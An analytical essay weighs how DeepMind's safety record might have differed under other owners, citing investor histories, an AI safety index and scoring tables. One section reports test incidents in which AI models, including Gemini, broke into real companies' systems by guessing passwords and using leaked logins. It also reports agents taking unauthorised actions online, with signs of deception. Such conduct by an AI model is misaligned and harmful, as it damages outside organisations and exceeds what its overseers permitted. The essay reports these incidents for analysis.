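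That is a real sacrifice, and the best evidence that an independent DeepMind could have kept its ban on military use. But the company that made it had large revenues. A DeepMind with six months of cash left and a defence ministry among its few possible customers would have found it harder to refuse.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is independent of large companies in any strong sense. OpenAI relied on Microsoft's computers for years, and Anthropic rents much of its computing from Amazon and Google. Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop began with similar ties to Google, which Axios reports is both its cloud provider and an investor. Axios also writes that OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, more than 20 times what DeepMind lost in 2019, and was testing adverts to show investors that it could earn money. DeepMind's founders had reason to worry about Facebook partly because it sold advertising,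 but OpenAI turned to advertising without such an owner.

Independence did little to slow the AI race. *Book review* says that OpenAI, an independent laboratory, rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Anthropic, also independent, had such a chatbot but was holding it back. Google declared its "code red" soon after ChatGPT's release. An independent DeepMind might have been as careful as Anthropic or as hurried as OpenAI.

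### What the investors could have done

An independent DeepMind would have had no parent company to overrule it, so any outside check would have come from its shareholders and directors. British law lets shareholders remove a director by a simple majority vote. If each share carried one vote, Founders Fund could in principle have removed Hassabis with its own 27% and another 23%, or just over half of the shares held by neither the fund nor the founders.

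Founders Fund was unlikely to try to remove Hassabis. Gabriele (2025) writes in *No Rivals* that Thiel, Nosek and Ken Howery started the fund in 2005 with a promise never to remove entrepreneurs from their own companies. That promise would have protected Hassabis from impatient shareholders, but it would also have protected him if he had become reckless, when oversight is most useful.

Thiel had no obvious wish to use his stake to promote safety. One of the fund's most profitable investments was Palantir, which he co-founded and which sells software to armies and intelligence agencies, so he would have been very unlikely to insist on a ban on military use. He would most likely have demanded a sale at a good price once the fund needed its money back. Google would have been the natural buyer, perhaps in 2017 or 2018, and by then the founders might have had less bargaining power than in 2013.

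Nosek cared more about who owned DeepMind, as his work with Musk shows. But he held his board seat for Founders Fund, so it would probably have gone to a colleague when he left the fund in 2017 to start another firm. Chau was more interested in the science than in product plans, according to tianpan.co, and she had already provided money when Thiel's partners would not. She could have given DeepMind time, but there is no record of what she thought about the dangers of AGI.

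Tallinn was the only one of the four who had invested largely because of those dangers. As a director with a tiny stake, he could ask questions, see the accounts and warn the other directors, but he could not have stopped anything without their support. Legg would have agreed with much of what he said. A few years later Tallinn had enough money to lead Anthropic's first funding round, so his influence might have grown if DeepMind had stayed small and cheap.

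The comparison below assumes that DeepMind stayed independent for at least five years, which is the unlikely case.

| Measure | Independent DeepMind, compared with Google | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Binding limits on use | Stronger, as long as it had enough money to refuse customers | Moderate (about 65%) |
| Support for safety research | A larger share of a much smaller budget, so probably less in total | Low (about 55%) |
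| Caution about release | More at first, less whenever it needed to impress investors | Low (about 55%) |
| Who can overrule the lab | Almost nobody at first, later its largest funder | Fairly high (about 75%) |
| Racing effect | Somewhat smaller until about 2018 | Low (about 55%) |

An independent DeepMind might have done less to set off a race in AI, because Musk would have been less afraid of a struggling London company with 100 employees that he partly owned than of a DeepMind owned by Google. Google Brain would still have worried him. Without AlphaGo, governments and companies might also have taken longer to become interested in advanced AI.

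### British ownership

Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, later argued for another kind of independence, in which Britain would own DeepMind. Nobody in government seems to have considered this in 2013. Hogarth set out his concerns about the sale in a 2018 essay, *AI Nationalism*, and became chair of the government's AI safety taskforce in 2023.

Ministers also had almost no legal power to stop Google. Under the law at the time, they could intervene in a takeover on only a few grounds, such as national security. In most cases, the British company also needed a turnover above £70 million, or the deal had to create or increase a market share of at least 25%. DeepMind had no revenue. Since January 2022, anyone who wants to buy more than 25% of a British company in certain areas of AI has had to tell the government first, and ministers can block the sale.

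The British government could have made its own offer. The £400 million that Google reportedly paid was about 9% of Britain's annual science budget of £4.6 billion, which the government had frozen for several years. By 2019, DeepMind's running costs would have taken 16% of a budget that size. In March 2014, two months after the sale, the government announced £42 million over five years for a new national data science institute named after Alan Turing, which was less than DeepMind lost in 2015 alone.

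A state-owned DeepMind would have had no shareholders to satisfy and could have published its safety research freely. But the government would also have run the armed forces. Ministers could have lifted a ban on military use whenever they thought national security required it, and the founders would have had no other owner to appeal to.

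## Comparing the four outcomes

DeepMind's ownership also affected other companies. OpenAI's founders did not want Google to reach AGI first, former OpenAI employees later started Anthropic, and ChatGPT's success pushed Google to hurry its own products. If a different owner had prevented or delayed these events, the effect could have outweighed everything that owner did within DeepMind.

### Would Altman still have started OpenAI?

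On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

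The date of the email weakens two popular explanations of OpenAI's origin. The SpaceX meeting that left Hassabis feeling double-crossed took place in August, almost three months after Altman and Musk began discussing a rival laboratory. If Musk and Page quarrelled in July 2015, Page's insult, which Musk blamed in court, also came too late to prompt the idea. Musk's earlier arguments with Page probably made him receptive to it, but Altman proposed it.

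Altman wrote about Google and did not mention DeepMind. Google would still have had Google Brain no matter who bought DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's most important recruit, worked there. Altman had also published essays on the dangers of machine intelligence earlier that year, so his interest did not depend on one acquisition. But Google would have looked less likely to win without DeepMind, and wanting "someone other than Google" to succeed would have been a less urgent reason to start a laboratory.

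OpenAI needed someone to propose it, rich people to back it and leading researchers to join it. The table gives a rough estimate of how likely each would have looked in January 2014, and the product of those probabilities.

| Owner of DeepMind | Altman tries | Backers pay | Researchers join | Chance of an OpenAI by 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 90% | 90% | 80% | 65% |
| Facebook | 90% | 80% | 80% | 58% |
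| Musk | 80% | 40% | 80% | 26% |
| Independent | 80% | 70% | 80% | 45% |

The figure for Google is below 100%, even though OpenAI exists, because OpenAI's success was far from certain in advance. Using 100% would make every alternative look better at preventing a race simply because we know what happened under Google.

A sale to Facebook would have changed little. Page would still have run Google and held the same opinions about machines replacing people. Hassabis, whom Musk personally feared, would still have been pursuing AGI. Zuckerberg would not have reassured Musk either, who said in 2017 that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

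Musk's ownership would have made the biggest difference, because he would have had little reason to fund a competitor to his own laboratory. Altman might have started OpenAI without him, since other people gave more than two-thirds of its donations, and Altman and Greg Brockman had at first planned to raise only $100 million. Altman was already considering other billionaires in June 2015, when he suggested Bill Gates, eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz for a governing board. But Musk's name and the promised billion dollars helped persuade researchers to turn down very high salaries elsewhere, and some of the other donors may have given because he did. Altman might also have offered to help Musk's DeepMind instead of competing with it.

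Independence falls in between. People who feared Google could have funded DeepMind, a small London laboratory that needed money, more quickly than they could have started a new one. But Musk probably would not have been content to support a company he did not control, given what he asked of OpenAI two years later.

### What Google would have done with Brain

If Google had lost DeepMind, it could have partly replaced it. $650 million would have paid 100 researchers $500,000 a year for 13 years. Google had also bought a tiny company in March 2013 owned by Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, including Sutskever. The three had built the neural network that won the previous year's image-recognition contest.

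If Google's directors had refused to buy a laboratory with no product, they probably would not have spent the money on building one either. Google Brain would more likely have grown through work that paid for itself, such as speech recognition and translation.

Google Brain's work would have been enough to make modern chatbots possible, regardless of who owned DeepMind. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind these chatbots, in 2017 while working on translation. Google's staff then built a chatbot that the company was reluctant to release. Two of its creators, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release.

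DeepMind's main contribution to the AI race before 2022 was probably publicity. AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in China in May 2017, and two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Two months is too short to write such a plan, but AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol the year before could have influenced it. Facebook had its own team working on Go in 2015, so DeepMind would probably have beaten a champion at about the same time if Facebook had bought it. Under Musk or on its own, DeepMind would have had less money and taken longer.

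A sale to Facebook might have started a commercial race sooner. Google owned the two strongest AI laboratories for several years and had no reason to make them compete for customers. If Facebook had bought DeepMind, two advertising companies would each have owned one of these laboratories. This possibility roughly offsets the slightly lower chance that OpenAI would have existed.

### Was a race coming anyway?

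Mallaby leans towards thinking it was. He argues that laboratories lost their incentive to move gradually once the public embraced ChatGPT. His book also contains the argument that rivalry between the United States and China made rivalry among American companies almost impossible to restrain.

Peter McCluskey, an investor and blogger who reviewed the book, is not convinced by the argument about China, and is unsure whether it is Mallaby's own or Hassabis's. McCluskey points out that countries have signed nuclear treaties when they were more hostile to each other than America and China are now. He also thinks that most of Mallaby's evidence is about Altman and Musk, whose reasons for starting a race seem unrelated to China.

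The treaties are weak evidence that the race was avoidable. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s. So rivals can agree on limits, but these rivals did so when the race was well under way. McCluskey's point about motives is stronger. In May 2015, Altman gave Google as his reason and did not mention China, and no Chinese laboratory was then close to competing with DeepMind.

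Altman's argument that someone would eventually develop advanced AI also doesn't show that companies had to race to do it first. Starting another laboratory could make the outcome safer if it was more careful than Google, but it also added to the competition Google faced.

By the early 2020s a commercial race would have been hard to avoid, whoever owned DeepMind. The transformer was public, chips were improving, and people who thought Google too cautious could leave, as Character.AI's founders did. A fair guess is an 85% chance of a serious race by 2030 under any of the four outcomes. DeepMind's owner could have affected when the race began, perhaps by one to three years if OpenAI had never existed.

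A delay of that length would have given safety researchers more time, which was valuable when there were so few of them. But companies starting later would have had cheaper and more powerful chips, and could have caught up quickly. Anthropic would also not have been founded. A later race would therefore have been better, but by less than one might expect from the length of the delay.

### Do laboratories end up alike?

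If competition forces every laboratory into the same behaviour, it hardly matters who bought DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a useful test of whether laboratories do behave the same way, because it covers all the relevant companies. A panel of seven outside experts used public evidence and a survey to grade nine companies in six areas, on a scale where an F is 0, a C is 2.0 and an A+ is 4.3. The table shows the overall results and four of the areas.

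| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D | C− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C− | F | D+ |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | D | F | F |

Anthropic leads Google by 0.65, Google leads Meta by 0.69, and Meta leads xAI by 0.67. Musk's company, xAI, therefore comes last of the five, although he has warned about AI for longer than most of its competitors' leaders.

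These gaps overstate how much a different owner would have changed DeepMind. Google's grade depends partly on the people and research that came with DeepMind, and Facebook would have acquired them too. If the staff account for half of the gap between Google and Meta, the owner accounts for only about 0.35 points, roughly the difference between a C and a C−. The grades also change quickly. Since the previous edition, six months earlier, xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh and Meta has risen from sixth to fourth.

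The institute has ties to some of the companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, led Anthropic's first funding round, and Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015. These ties probably had little effect on the results, since the institute chose panel members without conflicts of interest and Musk's company failed. A more serious weakness is that companies control most of the evidence, so a company that publishes a lot can do better than one that is equally careful in private.

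The evidence for convergence is in the areas where safety requires the greatest sacrifices. None of the five got more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI more capable than people. The panel found no explicit strategy even at the best three. The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models become too dangerous, and that all four reversed earlier bans on military work between 2024 and 2026. Stuart Russell, a panel member, complained in comments published with the grades that companies now plan to release systems even when they are demonstrably unsafe.

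The main exception is that Anthropic resisted the Pentagon and refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The panel credited it for those limits but criticised its military work, and the company had still moved in the same direction as the others.

#### Models that broke into real companies

The panel saw no evidence from after 3 June 2026, so its grades do not reflect several incidents that companies disclosed that summer. In each case, a company or its contractor was testing how well a model could hack, and the model got into a real organisation's systems.

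OpenAI disclosed a case in July. Days later, Anthropic announced that it had found three in more than 141,000 test runs, according to Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. That is about one in every 47,000 runs, though many of those runs probably gave the model no chance to reach a real system. Meta disclosed a case on 5 August and blamed Irregular, an outside testing firm, for accidentally giving Meta's model access to the internet, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*.

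Google was using Irregular as well. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Irregular had invented a company for Gemini to attack, but its name overlapped with a real internet domain, and some of the test systems were connected to the internet by mistake. In one run, Gemini kept trying passwords until it got in. In two others, it found login details in public repositories. Google said that Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real, and that it had caused no damage.

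Because Meta and Google had the same contractor, these two cases are poor evidence about either owner. They do show that different companies can share a weakness, since both left an important safety test to a firm that set it up badly. A British government evaluation also points to a common problem in the technology. Anthropic and OpenAI have the best grades in the index, but the evaluation found that agents built on their models took unauthorised actions online, as Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

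The companies differed more in what they did afterwards. Gemini's break-ins happened in May, but Google did not confirm them until 18 September. According to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests*, The Wall Street Journal reported them first. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google was by then one of the few leading laboratories that had not disclosed such a lapse. Google had told the three affected companies, and may not have known about the break-ins immediately, but Meta was still more than six weeks quicker to tell the public.

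Google also said that it did not consider Gemini's behaviour to be misalignment, meaning that the model was pursuing something its makers did not intend. In September, Anthropic concluded that its own models' behaviour was misalignment, because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. The incidents may have differed enough to justify both conclusions, but Anthropic's was harder for a company to publish about itself.

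Google does not beat Musk's company, xAI, on every test either. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI compared protections against misuse and found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held up, while Google's and xAI's did not.

Owners therefore seem to affect how a laboratory tests its models, governs itself and reports its failures. They have much less effect on whether it has a plan for controlling AI that is more capable than people, or will stop while others continue. Someone who thinks those two questions matter most should care less about who ran DeepMind and more about how many competitors its sale created.

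### Scoring the alternatives

The scores below compare each alternative with Google on the five measures. They run from −2 (much more dangerous than Google) to +2 (much safer), with a plausible range in brackets. All are judgements, and another reader of the same evidence could reasonably move many of them by half a point or more. The independence column assumes that DeepMind stayed independent for at least five years.

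| Measure | Facebook | Musk | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding limits on use | −1 (−2 to 0): refused an ethics board | −0.5 (−1.5 to +1): might have promised one, then ignored it | +1 (−0.5 to +2): no owner to remove them |
| Support for safety research | −0.5 (−1.5 to +0.5): sceptical leaders | 0 (−1 to +1): more interest, less money | −0.5 (−1.5 to +1): small budget |
| Caution about release | −0.5 (−1.5 to +0.5): habit of publishing | −0.5 (−1.5 to +0.5): hurries when behind | 0 (−1 to +1): careful until short of money |
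| Who can overrule the lab | −1 (−2 to 0): Zuckerberg, early | −1.5 (−2 to −0.5): Musk, often | +0.5 (−1 to +1): founders, then funders |
| Racing effect | 0 (−1 to +1): OpenAI still likely | +0.5 (−1 to +1.5): OpenAI less likely | +0.5 (−0.5 to +1.5): less alarming to others |

The scores for who can overrule the lab rest on the assumption that DeepMind's founders would usually have been more careful than its owner. If that assumption is wrong, independence would deserve a negative score.

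xAI's grades might seem to justify lower scores for Musk. But the panel found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, whereas DeepMind would have brought him Shane Legg. His racing score is also lower than the table of chances for OpenAI alone would suggest, since a quarrel with Hassabis in 2017 or 2018 could have created another competitor.

The total depends on how much each measure counts. One set of weights below mostly emphasizes conduct inside the laboratory, and the other mostly emphasizes the race.

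| Measure | Conduct counts most | Race counts most |
|---|---|---|
| Binding limits on use | 25% | 10% |
| Support for safety research | 25% | 10% |
| Caution about release | 25% | 10% |
| Who can overrule the lab | 15% | 10% |
| Racing effect | 10% | 60% |

For Facebook, the first set of weights gives 0.25 × (−1) + 0.25 × (−0.5) + 0.25 × (−0.5) + 0.15 × (−1) + 0.10 × 0 = −0.65. The ranges in the next table run from the total with every score at its lowest to the total with every score at its highest.

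| Outcome | Total if conduct counts most | Total if the race counts most |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | +0.25 (−0.95 to +1.30) | +0.40 (−0.70 to +1.40) |
| Google | 0 | 0 |
| Musk | −0.43 (−1.40 to +0.70) | +0.05 (−1.20 to +1.10) |
| Facebook | −0.65 (−1.65 to +0.35) | −0.30 (−1.30 to +0.70) |

Independence ranks first and Facebook last under both sets of weights. Musk moves from below Google to just above it when the race gets the most weight, but a lead of 0.05 is too small to be meaningful. Every range includes zero, so on this evidence any of the three could have been safer or more dangerous than Google. The ends of the ranges are unlikely because they require every judgement to be wrong in the same direction.

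Google's conduct scores zero only because it is the reference point. The safety panel gave the company a C, so an alternative could score well here and still be dangerous.

### What would probably have followed if Google had withdrawn

Independence does best in the table, but it would not have been the most likely result if Google had dropped out. The following combines the earlier estimates for each buyer and for how long an independent DeepMind would have lasted.

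| Outcome if Google withdrew | Rough probability |
|---|---|
| Facebook buys DeepMind | 50% |
| Musk buys DeepMind | 10% |
| DeepMind stays independent until at least 2020 | 10% |
| DeepMind stays independent for a time and then sells | 30% |

In the last case, the buyer would quite possibly still have been Google, two or three years later, so that case scores roughly zero. (A late sale to Google might also have prompted Musk to start OpenAI in 2017 instead of 2015.) Weighting the totals by probability gives an average of about −0.34 if conduct counts most, and −0.1 if the race does. On these judgements, Google's withdrawal would probably have made matters somewhat worse, because Facebook was next in line to buy DeepMind.

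These results depend most on whether Altman could have started OpenAI without Musk. If the race counts most and Altman would have found other backers just as easily, Musk's racing score falls to 0 and his total to −0.25, barely better than Facebook's. With the same weighting, if OpenAI would never have existed without Musk and nobody else had filled its place, his racing score might be +1.5, which would bring his total to +0.65, ahead of independence. Altman's 2015 messages to other possible donors would help settle this, as would evidence of whether Sutskever would have left Google for a laboratory without Musk's backing.
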